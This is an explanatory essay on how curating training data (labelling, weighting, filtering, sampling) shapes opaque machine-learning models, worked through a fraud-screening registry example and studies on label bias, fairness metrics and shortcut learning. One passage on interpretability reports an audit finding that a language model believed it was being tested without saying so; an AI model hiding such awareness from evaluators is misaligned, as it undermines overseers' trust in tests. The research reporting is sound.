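# Curating training data to control opaque machine-learning models in organizations

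## How training data shapes a model that nobody can inspect

Organizations use machine-learning models to pick out suspicious tax returns, rank job applicants, read medical scans and answer letters from customers. Programmers write a procedure that extracts a pattern from examples, instead of writing the model's rules themselves. The pattern is often so intricate that even the model's makers cannot follow how it reaches a particular answer. Curators of training data try to control the model by choosing, labelling, weighting, correcting and sometimes discarding the examples. This approach is attractive because people can read the examples, or at least a sample of them, whereas the finished model is a mass of numbers.

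### From records to a model

For example, a business registry that receives thousands of company registrations a year, but can investigate only some of them for fraud, might want a model that picks out the ones worth a caseworker's time.

The model is a formula that takes the recorded facts of one registration as input (industry code, address, starting capital, and the number of other companies at that address) and produces a score between 0 and 1. The registry flags every registration whose score passes a threshold. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, a few hundred in a small model and many billions in a large one. To set them, the registry needs training data, which consists of old registrations that are each labeled "fraud" or "no fraud".

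Training is the search for parameter values that bring the scores close to the labels. In symbols, the software looks for the parameters θ that make this sum as small as possible:

w₁ · ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + w₂ · ℓ(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + wₙ · ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)

Here xᵢ is the input for registration i, yᵢ is its label (1 for fraud, 0 for none), f is the design of the formula, ℓ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label, and wᵢ is the weight of the example, normally 1. For a neural network, the software starts from arbitrary parameters, works out which small change to each would lower the sum, makes those changes and repeats. A flexible formula can memorise its examples, so the registry keeps some registrations out of training as a held-out test set and checks the finished model on them.

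The programmers choose f and ℓ, but the model learns about companies only through x, y and w. Two algorithms with identical code can therefore work "wildly differently", as the philosopher Robbins wrote in *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019). His example is a face-recognition system that was trained only on images of old white men and fails on young black women.

The same problem can arise at the registry, where it is harder to see. Suppose the registry holds 10,000 files on construction firms and 10,000 on restaurants, and 4% of each are fraudulent. Its investigators distrusted builders, so they opened half of the construction files but only a tenth of the restaurant files. They picked files at random within each trade and caught every fraud in the files they opened. Someone then recorded all the unopened files as "no fraud". The records now list 200 frauds among the builders and 40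 among the restaurants, and a model trained on them will score builders as five times the risk. If a neighbouring registry opened a tenth of both, the same code would produce a model that scores the two trades equally.

### Why nobody can follow the model

*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021), a study set in the Danish Business Authority, traces opacity to deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the nature of the models themselves. A supplier may refuse to show the authority its code, which a better contract can fix. Caseworkers may be unable to read the code, in which case the authority can hire someone who can. Neither remedy helps when the model itself is too complex. A model is opaque in this strict sense when people cannot in practice follow how it gets from input to output, even with its code and parameters in front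 of them. The paper's example is a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters.

A much smaller model can also be opaque. A decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, is readable. Gradient boosting adds up a long series of such trees, each fitted to the errors the earlier ones left, and the result usually predicts better but is far harder to explain. Boosted trees are among the strongest methods for records in rows and columns like the registry's, so the registry has a reason to give up readability. Asatiani and colleagues call this the trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pointed to a legal consequence in mortgage assessment, where opacity blocks the use of AI altogether because the law requires explainable decisions.

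An organization can keep the opaque model and attach a second program that explains its outputs, but these explanations can mislead. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens, with examples from credit scoring. An explanation may cite the applicant's stable employment when the model does not use employment. A popular method that estimates how much each input contributed to the score can identify different inputs as important when run twice on the same case. A bank can also choose which true explanation to give, telling an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan but not that being male would have done so too. The paper does not conclude that explanations are worthless, but an organization that relies on them to find bias also has to establish that the second program, itself complicated, represents the model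 faithfully.

Other researchers try to understand how large networks work internally, but this field, called interpretability, has become less ambitious. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years seeking a complete understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that this had proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

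Tools that partly explain a model's internal activity have become useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe a network's internal activity in words, and another to rebuild the activity from those words alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain some of the information in the original activity. In an audit before release, the method found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed that someone was testing it but its output did not mention this. However, the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

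Some recent work suggests that networks may be easier to interpret than researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled networks. In preliminary audits of one open language model, roughly 90% of the units counted had one main function and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The hypothesis may be right, which would be very good news, but knowing what each part responds to is still some way from knowing why the whole model flagged one bakery and passed another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also find single neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For now,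 a registry that wants to limit its model cannot count on being able to interpret it.

### Robbins's envelope

Robbins proposes leaving the model opaque and controlling what surrounds it. In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot's arm can reach, and factories mark it on the floor so that people keep out. The philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the idea to whole environments. A dishwasher succeeds because its makers put a simple machine inside a closed box, whereas a humanoid robot at the sink would break the plates. Floridi used the idea to describe when machines work, and Robbins turns it into a condition for when they are acceptable. Under this condition, people may use an opaque system if they know its training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries (the range of situations it can meet), and limit its use accordingly.

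For the registry, this means knowing which old files the model was trained on, which fields it takes as input, and that it can output only "flag" or "no flag". The registry also has to know that the model's function is to pick files for a caseworker, never to refuse a registration, and that it will process only new domestic registrations. If the registry cannot know or enforce even one of these conditions, and harm could result, Robbins would oppose using the model.

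Robbins tests the idea on a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Its worst mistake is to miss one, which leaves the caller no worse off than if the program did not exist. The same is true when the registry's model misses a fraud, but only if caseworkers keep checking as they did before and the registry does not cut other checks because it has a model. Robbins also concedes that an enveloped machine may be very bad at its job, and that enveloping a machine does not settle which jobs it should have. He thinks a person refused a loan deserves reasons even if the machine is enveloped.

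Training data differs from the other four items. Restricting inputs, outputs, function and boundaries determines where the model operates and how much damage one output can do, but has little effect on which companies it flags. The model that is biased against builders uses only permitted fields, gives only permitted outputs and stays within its function. Deleting the industry code from the inputs may not help, since another field, such as a trade association's address, can serve as a proxy that stands in for the missing code. To change the pattern without opening the model, the registry has to change the training data. Robbins writes that when data are known to be biased, the remedy is to fix them if possible, and that envelopment is the wrong response. Asatiani and colleagues go further and count the curation of training data among the methods of envelopment.

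Curating data before training has an advantage over trying to remove knowledge afterwards. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making a finished language model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

But training data sets only a statistical limit, which is weaker than the word "envelope" suggests. A program that can output only legal moves in the game of Go will never output anything else. Choosing training examples can't guarantee that. It makes some behaviour more likely and some less likely, and it may determine very little about how the model responds to an input unlike anything in the training data. An organization that needs a hard limit has to get it from the other four items.

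### What curation consists of

The operations come roughly in this order.

1. Defining the target. "Fraud" could mean a conviction, a caseworker's suspicion or an unpaid tax bill after a year. Each is a proxy for what the registry cares about, and each would produce a different model.
2. Choosing sources: which years, which regions, and whether the files come from tip-offs or from random checks.
3. Labelling. Someone has to decide who attaches the answers, under what instructions, and what happens when two caseworkers disagree. A systematic difference between the recorded label and the truth is label bias, and the restaurant files are full of it.
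4. Weighting, which raises or lowers w for some examples and leaves their content alone.
5. Cleaning, meaning the correction or removal of records that are wrong, such as duplicates, mistyped codes and labels that an appeal overturned.
6. Filtering, which takes out records that may be perfectly accurate but that the model should not learn from.
7. Adding examples where the collection is thin, for instance by investigating a few hundred more restaurants.
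8. Freezing and retraining. The registry fixes one version of the model, tests it, and later replaces it with another trained on a dataset that people have reviewed (batch retraining). The alternative, online learning, lets the model keep adjusting itself from incoming cases.

A frozen model is vulnerable to drift, a change in the world after training that makes the learned patterns less accurate. For example, when fraudsters move to new addresses, the model still associates fraud with the old ones. Online learning can adapt the model to such changes, but it uses cases that nobody has reviewed.

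The supplier of a large language model usually does the pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on an enormous body of text. The organization that uses the model may control only the fine-tuning, a further round of training on its own smaller dataset.

Filtering would correct the registry's data in the example. If the registry drops every file that no investigator opened, it keeps 5,000 construction files with 200 frauds and 1,000 restaurant files with 40. The fraud rate is then 4% in both trades, as it should be. This removes 14,000 of the 20,000 records, and it works only because the investigators picked files at random within each trade. If they had opened the files that looked suspicious to them, the remaining data would still reflect their suspicions.

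### Errors that a test finds and errors that it misses

Some errors are random, as when a clerk mistypes a code or a caseworker has a bad day. These don't affect any particular group, and with enough records much of their effect averages out. Other errors fall mainly on one group, perhaps because the training data include few companies of that kind. Overall accuracy can hide this, since a model that does badly on a twentieth of all companies can still do well on average. Counting errors on the held-out test separately for each group reveals the problem, if the data include each company's group.

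The model's bias against builders is harder to detect because the test set comes from the same files. Its labels miss the same restaurant frauds, so the model's predictions match them and the model passes. Counting by trade does not help, because the count relies on the false labels. To discover the bias, the registry needs information from outside the dataset, such as a fresh investigation of randomly chosen companies.

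Even with true labels, "how often is the model wrong about honest companies?" has several answers. The counts below are invented.

| | Small firms | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|
| All registrations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 900 | 960 |
| Fraudulent | 100 | 40 |
| Honest and flagged | 90 | 48 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 60 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 90 / 900 = 10% | 48 / 960 = 5% |
| False discovery rate | 90 / 150 = 60% | 48 / 60 = 80% |
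| False positive share | 90 / 1,000 = 9% | 48 / 1,000 = 4.8% |

The false positive rate is the share of honest firms that the model flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged firms that are honest. The false positive share is the share of all firms in the group that are honest but flagged. The model treats small firms worse by the false positive rate and the false positive share, but it treats larger firms worse by the false discovery rate. Such measures conflict for mathematical reasons whenever the groups differ in their rates of fraud, so the conflict is not specific to the invented numbers used here.

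Some of these measures also take more work to obtain than others. If caseworkers check every flagged firm, the registry can calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share from those checks and a count of firms. To calculate the false positive rate, it also needs to know how many unflagged firms are honest, which requires investigations it would not otherwise make.

### Where the evidence comes from

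Mathematical theory can prove that no dataset can achieve certain goals, though only under the theory's assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers train the same model design on different data, so a difference in behaviour must come from the data. They can also insert errors deliberately, so they know the correct answers, which users of a working registry seldom do. Field trials allow less control but test whether an improvement persists with real cases and caseworkers.

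Audits of systems in use can uncover harm that the owners missed and sometimes trace it to a particular label or data source, but auditors rarely get to test a fix. Case studies describe how curation fits with an organization's other safeguards, usually without a comparison to an organization that didn't curate its data. Interviews and fieldwork show how people who make datasets work under deadlines and budgets, as they describe it or as an observer sees it. Laws and standards specify what an organization must do or document, but compliance is weak evidence that a model makes fewer mistakes.

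## What theory says better data can and cannot fix

Suppose the registry finds that its model makes errors more often on small firms than on larger ones. The registry could investigate more small firms, record more facts about each firm, or train a different kind of model. All of these cost money, and which one helps depends on where the errors come from.

### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a group's error into noise, bias and variance. The definitions use a thought experiment in which the registry draws many training sets of the same size from the same population and trains one model on each.

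Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the recorded facts. If 100 firms have identical records and 30 of them are fraudulent, the best a model can do is pass all 100, and it will be wrong about 30. Bias arises when the majority vote of the many models differs from this best prediction, typically because the formula is too rigid to fit the group. Variance arises when a single model departs from the majority vote because of accidents in its own training set. For groups A and B:

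error in A = noise in A + bias in A + variance in A

gap = |(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)|

For yes-or-no predictions, some contributions to error are negative, because a model that disagrees with a mistaken majority is right. "Bias" here means a statistical quantity, not prejudice, although Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) found both meanings in the 6,520 articles they analysed for *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*.

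More examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias. Only better measurement reduces noise. To do that, the registry would have to find a fact that separates the 30 fraudulent firms from the 70 honest ones. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, a model can have equal expected errors in both only with additional information or by doing worse than it could on at least one of them.

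They also trained models to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they increased the training examples from 1,000 to 10,000, the gap between the shares of high-earning women and high-earning men that the models missed fell by 40%. But the gap in false positive rates was about 8 percentage points on the full data, and their fitted curves put it at about 8 points even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the recorded facts may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, in which case classifying managerial jobs more finely would help more than adding people to the data.

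An organization can rarely measure noise directly, because that requires knowing the best possible classifier, which is typically unavailable (*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, 2023). But the registry can train on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of its data and see whether the gap is still shrinking. It can also compare two kinds of model on the same data, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

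### How many examples from each group

If more examples would help, the registry still has to decide which firms to investigate. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error in group g as

error ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups. The constants σ and τ measure how much the group's error depends on each of these numbers, p and q set how fast the error falls, and δ is the part that no amount of data removes. All the constants can differ between groups, but the result below requires p and q to be the same for everyone.

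Let γ be the group's share of the population. The share of the training set that minimises the average error over the whole population is then

best share for g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / the sum of the same expression over all groups

At this split, moving one more investigation from one group to another no longer lowers the average.

For example, suppose partnerships make up 10% of registrations and limited companies 90%, the registry can carry out 10,000 investigations, and p = 1 and σ² = 40 for both groups. The square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.316 and 0.949, so the best share for partnerships is 0.316 / 1.265 = 25%. The table gives the part of the error that depends on each group's own numbers, in percentage points.

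| Partnerships in the training set | Error, partnerships | Error, companies | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (proportional) | 4.0 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 2,500 (best average) | 1.6 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 5,000 (equal) | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Sampling the minority at two and a half times its share lowers the average error, so the registry would have reason to do it even if it cared only about overall accuracy. An equal split gives the partnerships their lowest error of the three sampling options, but it returns the average error to its original level.

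An exponent of 1 is optimistic for real data. Rolf and colleagues estimated exponents of about 0.5 for photographs of animals and vehicles, 0.20 for images of skin lesions from patients aged 55 or over, and less than 0.1 for several groups in other datasets. With p = 0.5, the best share in this example falls to 19%. Halving the first term of the equation takes four times as many examples if p is 0.5 and 32 times as many if p is 0.2.

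The researchers also warn against taking their estimates as prescriptions. In one test, they used a small pilot sample of book reviews to choose the mix of genres for a larger dataset. On average, the method gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than proportional or equal sampling did. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in the largest dataset ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

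Some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied pretrained networks, which convert each input into an internal list of numbers before a last step turns that list into an answer. They prove that if these lists look nearly the same for two groups among cases with the same label, retraining only the last step on a different mix of the groups can do little to change either group's accuracy specifically. In their experiments, a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had been trained on none from that source. Alloula and colleagues also tried fitting power-law curves like those of Rolf and colleagues, but the fits were unstable.

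Giving extra weight to existing files is a poor substitute for collecting new ones. If the registry has only 100 partnerships and counts each ten times, partnerships get their proper influence on the model, but any chance peculiarities of those 100 files also count ten times.

### Why more data does not cure label bias

These results take the labels as true, and Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis.

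Suppose instead that 10% of firms in both A and B commit fraud, but investigators detect 50% of the frauds in A and 90% of those in B. They never accuse an honest firm. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, give the general relation between true and recorded labels. For each group,

recorded rate = (share of frauds labelled as fraud) × true rate + (share of honest firms labelled as fraud) × (1 − true rate)

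This comes to 0.5 × 10% + 0 × 90% = 5% in A and 0.9 × 10% + 0 × 90% = 9% in B. A model trained on these records learns that B is nearly twice as risky as A.

The equation does not include the number of records. Chance would typically move the recorded rate by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction with 1,000 records from A, and by about 0.02 with a million. More data therefore bring the model closer to the incorrect rate of 5%.

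As with the builders and restaurants, the biased model passes a test on held-out records. A perfect model would look worse. Among 1,000 firms from each group, it would flag exactly the 100 frauds in each, but 50 of its flags in A would look like false alarms according to the test labels, compared with 10 in B. Someone who relied on this test would conclude that the perfect model was unfair to A and might well replace it with the biased one.

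If the registry knew the detection rates, it could correct its recorded fraud rates by dividing by them: 5% / 0.5 = 10%. But a recorded rate of 5% fits a true rate of 10% with half of the frauds detected, 5% with all of them detected, or 20% with a quarter detected. This is why *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the true labels as difficult to learn without additional assumptions. Instead of making an assumption, the registry could investigate a new random sample of firms. Among 500 firms from A, it would find about 50 frauds rather than the 25 expected from its records, and chance would hardly ever produce a difference that large.

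Label bias can also arise when the records are accurate but the organization uses a proxy as its label, as when a health system uses the cost of care to measure illness.

### When only investigated cases have outcomes

If the registry drops its unopened files, it has selective labels: it knows the outcome only for the firms that someone investigated. Favier and colleagues treat the case in which a record's chance of entering the dataset depends on its group and its true outcome. For each group,

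recorded odds = (chance that a fraudulent firm enters / chance that an honest firm enters) × true odds

If investigators are three times as likely to open the file of a fraudulent A firm as that of an honest one, true odds of 1 to 9 become recorded odds of 3 to 9, and a fraud rate of 10% is recorded as 25%. If they pick B firms at random, the recorded rate stays at 10%. Dropping the unopened files worked for the builders and restaurants because, within each trade, investigators were as likely to open the file of an honest firm as that of a fraudulent one.

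Favier and colleagues suspect a distortion of this kind in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The training data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more willing to report foreigners than Dutch people for the same offence. This explanation is plausible, but they don't claim to have shown it.

The equation also assumes that caseworkers' choices depend on nothing else in the file, but real caseworkers also look at addresses, industries and other details. If they never investigate a certain kind of firm, the dataset contains no outcomes for it, and no weighting can supply them. The problem can also reinforce itself, because once caseworkers investigate the firms that the model flags, the model's scores determine which outcomes enter the next training set. The registry can limit this by reserving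 some investigations for firms chosen at random.

The problem is harder to solve in criminal justice. According to FBI statistics cited in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people recorded as not having reoffended may therefore not have been caught, and a court cannot investigate a random sample of citizens to find out.

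### Deleting the sensitive column

Deleting the group column may not remove bias, because other columns can serve as proxies for group membership. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) calls this the redlining effect.

Much of the gap between the groups can remain even if the model never receives the group. Suppose the recorded rates are again 5% in A and 9% in B, the groups are equally large, and the model receives only the region. If 90% of A firms are in the north and 90% of B firms are in the south, the recorded rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 9% = 5.4% among northern firms and 8.6% among southern firms. The average score is then 5.7% for A and 8.3% for B, which leaves nearly two thirds of the original gap.

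The registry could delete the region too, but each deletion removes information that may help detect fraud. Either way, it should keep the group column for its own staff, who need it to count errors by group and calculate the weights in the next method.

### Reweighting and what it assumes

Kamiran and Calders also describe a way to choose the weights of training examples, which the city of Amsterdam later tried in the field.

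The aim is a dataset in which group and label are statistically independent, so that knowing a firm's group says nothing about its label. In such a dataset, the share of examples with a given group and label is P(group) × P(label). In the actual data the share is P(group, label). If every example in that cell gets the weight w, the weighted share is w × P(group, label), so the registry needs

w × P(group, label) = P(group) × P(label)

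and therefore

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The documentation of Holistic AI, a software library, puts it as the expected probability over the observed one.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 600 belong to group A and 400 to group B. In group A, 300 people (50%) have a positive label, and in group B, 80 (20%) do, for a total of 380.

| Cell | People | Calculation | Weight | Weighted count |
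|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 300 | 0.6 × 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.76 | 228 |
| A, negative | 300 | 0.6 × 0.62 / 0.30 | 1.24 | 372 |
| B, positive | 80 | 0.4 × 0.38 / 0.08 | 1.9 | 152 |
| B, negative | 320 | 0.4 × 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.775 | 248 |

After weighting, the positive rate is 38% in both groups (228 / 600 in A and 152 / 400 in B). The groups keep their sizes, and nobody's label changes.

Using reweighting to correct biased data means assuming that the true rates are equal across groups and that the recorded difference is an artefact. Kamiran and Calders make this assumption in a scenario where several researchers interview hospital patients and one diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others. They consider it more likely that the interviewers differ than that the patients do. In another scenario, ethnicity predicts whether relatives would help a borrower to repay a loan. The difference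 in risk may be real, but a bank is not allowed to use ethnicity to predict it. Reweighting then enforces a legal or moral rule, with some loss of accuracy, rather than correcting a mistake.

The formula gives the same result in each of these situations. For two equally large groups with recorded rates of 5% and 9%, it changes both rates to 7%. If the true rates are both 10%, the groups are now equal but their rates are still too low. If the recorded rates were correct, the registry has introduced an error into both groups.

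Reweighting also doesn't correct any firm's label. Favier and colleagues stress that undoing label bias means changing the labels of the right people, and that rebalancing the totals can lead further from the truth. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), which treats only yes-or-no classifiers, reports that reweighting works well under its own model of labelling bias. A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose group A contains two kinds of firm, with true fraud rates of 10% and 80%, and investigators detect half of the frauds. The recorded rates are 5% and 40%, so a model that flags anything above 50% flags neither kind. If the registry triples the weight of the positive labels in A, the rates become 14% and 67%. The model now flags the right firms, but its scores still differ from the true rates. The factor of three comes from knowing that investigators detect half of the frauds.

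Measured accuracy is a poor guide to whether reweighting has helped if the test labels carry the same bias as the training labels. A correction that brings the model closer to the truth can then appear to lower accuracy. Favier and colleagues therefore call the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false in such cases. They cite simulations by Wick and co-authors in which fairness corrections raised accuracy on unbiased labels.

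### Error measures that cannot all be equal

The conflict between error measures follows from arithmetic and arises even with true labels. The base rate, p, is the share of firms in the group that are fraudulent. Precision is the share of flagged firms that are fraudulent (1 minus the false discovery rate), and the miss rate is the share of fraudulent firms that the model fails to flag.

Among N firms, the model correctly flags N × p × (1 − miss rate). For each correct flag it makes (1 − precision) / precision false ones. Dividing the false flags by the number of honest firms, N × (1 − p), gives Chouldechova's identity:

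false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

The earlier table of small and larger firms can serve as a check. Small firms had a base rate of 10%, a precision of 40% and a miss rate of 40%, which gives a false positive rate of 0.111 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 10%, as before. If larger firms, whose base rate is 4%, had the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rate would have to be 0.0417 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 3.75%. An honest small firm would then be more than two and a half times as likely to come under suspicion as an honest larger one.

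The best-known case is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the score's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both findings were correct, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, and with those different rates a score with equal precision for both groups could not also have equal error rates. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend.

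If the base rates differ and the model flags some frauds but also some honest firms, the identity implies that precision, false positive rates and miss rates cannot all be equal across the two groups. It still allows an organization to equalise any two of these, or to reduce every kind of error in both groups. The remaining gaps need not be large. Chouldechova shows that allowing a small difference in precision opens up a wide range of possible error rates, and an organization can choose among them by setting a different threshold for each group.

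Better data can change the numbers that go into the identity, but not the identity itself. New measurements may raise precision and so shrink the forced gap. Correcting label bias may change the base rates. In the example with recorded rates of 5% and 9%, the true rates are equal, so the conflict exists only in the records.

### One dataset, many models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a dataset often doesn't determine a model. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. The discussion so far has ignored this possibility for simplicity.

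The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is an epidemic. Early case numbers show how fast infections are growing, but that speed depends on both how readily the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. Infections grow by 10% a day early on if each infected person passes the disease to 0.3 others a day for 5 days, or to 0.15 others a day for 20 days. In the standard model the paper uses, about 6% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. Both cases fit the early data equally well, so the forecast depends on arbitrary choices, such as where the software starts its search for the best fit.

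The same thing happens with large networks. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers on identical data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs.

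Ten models for detecting eye disease differed only in their random starting values, yet their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence is weaker for models that classify skin conditions. Their accuracy varied within some skin types, but the variation looked larger than chance would explain for only one type, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory. In a language task, some models associated occupations with men or women much more strongly than others did, although all had similar test scores.

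Underspecification is a different problem from label bias, which every model trained on the registry's records would share. Some of the possible models may behave well, but ordinary training and testing cannot pick them out. Curators can narrow the choice by adding examples on which the models' outputs differ, such as images from the missing camera, if they know what is missing. Because of underspecification, the registry also cannot assume a new model will behave as well as the last one, even if both were trained on the same reviewed dataset. It has to stress-test each new version under particular conditions that the ordinary test does not cover.

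Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from the design of its dataset. Developers can predict a language model's average error in predicting text from its size and the computing power used to train it, and they have had some success predicting benchmark scores. For social bias, they mostly measure the finished model and then try to repair it. For example, matching training images to employment statistics is not enough to make an image generator depict women in each profession as often as women hold those jobs. According to Biderman and colleagues, no existing training method produces that result.

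This judgement about the state of research may be a little too bleak for simpler models. The curves of Rolf and colleagues and the theorem of Alloula and colleagues predict something about a group's accuracy from the make-up of the training data. But fitting the curves requires trial runs, and the theorem covers only retraining a network's last step. An organization that wants to know how a new dataset will affect its model still has to train the model on it and test it.

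## Experiments that change who and what is in the training data

Researchers have run this kind of test many times on public datasets. Most of these experiments use photographs or medical images, so a registry that works with company records has to apply the results with some care.

### Training on men and testing on women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in the training data of a network that detects 14 chest diseases. Their main source was a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each training set. The sets were the same size and contained as many cases of each disease among men as among women. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

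They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Models trained on X-rays from only one sex did worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the less common sex, the average AUC across diseases for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced training set. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and a second collection of X-rays.

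The researchers found no significant difference in performance for men between an all-male training set and one that was half women, although the balanced set contained only half as many images of men. This would be expected if the learning curve for men had already flattened.

Alloula and colleagues found that the result does not carry over to older patients. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute their own result to structural differences between men's and women's images.

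### A model that recognised the hospital

A model trained on a balanced mix of patients can still base its predictions on something other than the disease. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from the NIH, where 1.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two institutions combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

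The combined score was higher than either separate score because a model can raise it by ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's. A rule that did only this, without using the images, reached an AUC of 0.861. At a third institution, in Indiana, the network's AUC was 0.815.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

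To test whether the differing pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the institutions changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
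| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the ordinary test, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. The gap between the two columns is significant for all four unbalanced datasets and absent for the balanced one. The apparent decline within the Indiana column is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

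A person's sex can become a shortcut in the same way. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes disease classifiers trained on data in which the disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or present only in men. The paper concludes that shortcut learning led to sex bias in the classifiers, though the test pool numbered only 40.

Company files may contain similar traces. If one regional office leaves a certain field blank and also uncovers more fraud than others, a model can learn to treat the blank field as a sign of fraud.

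### When another source of data makes the model worse

An organization short of training examples may want to add some from elsewhere. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested how often this backfires. They used four public X-ray collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each and nine yes-or-no labels, most of them single diseases. For each label, they trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus those of a second hospital. They tested both models on new patients from both hospitals, which should have favoured the model trained on images from both.

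They divided the test patients into four groups (sick and healthy, at each hospital) and recorded the worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy in the group where it was lowest. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or about 43%.

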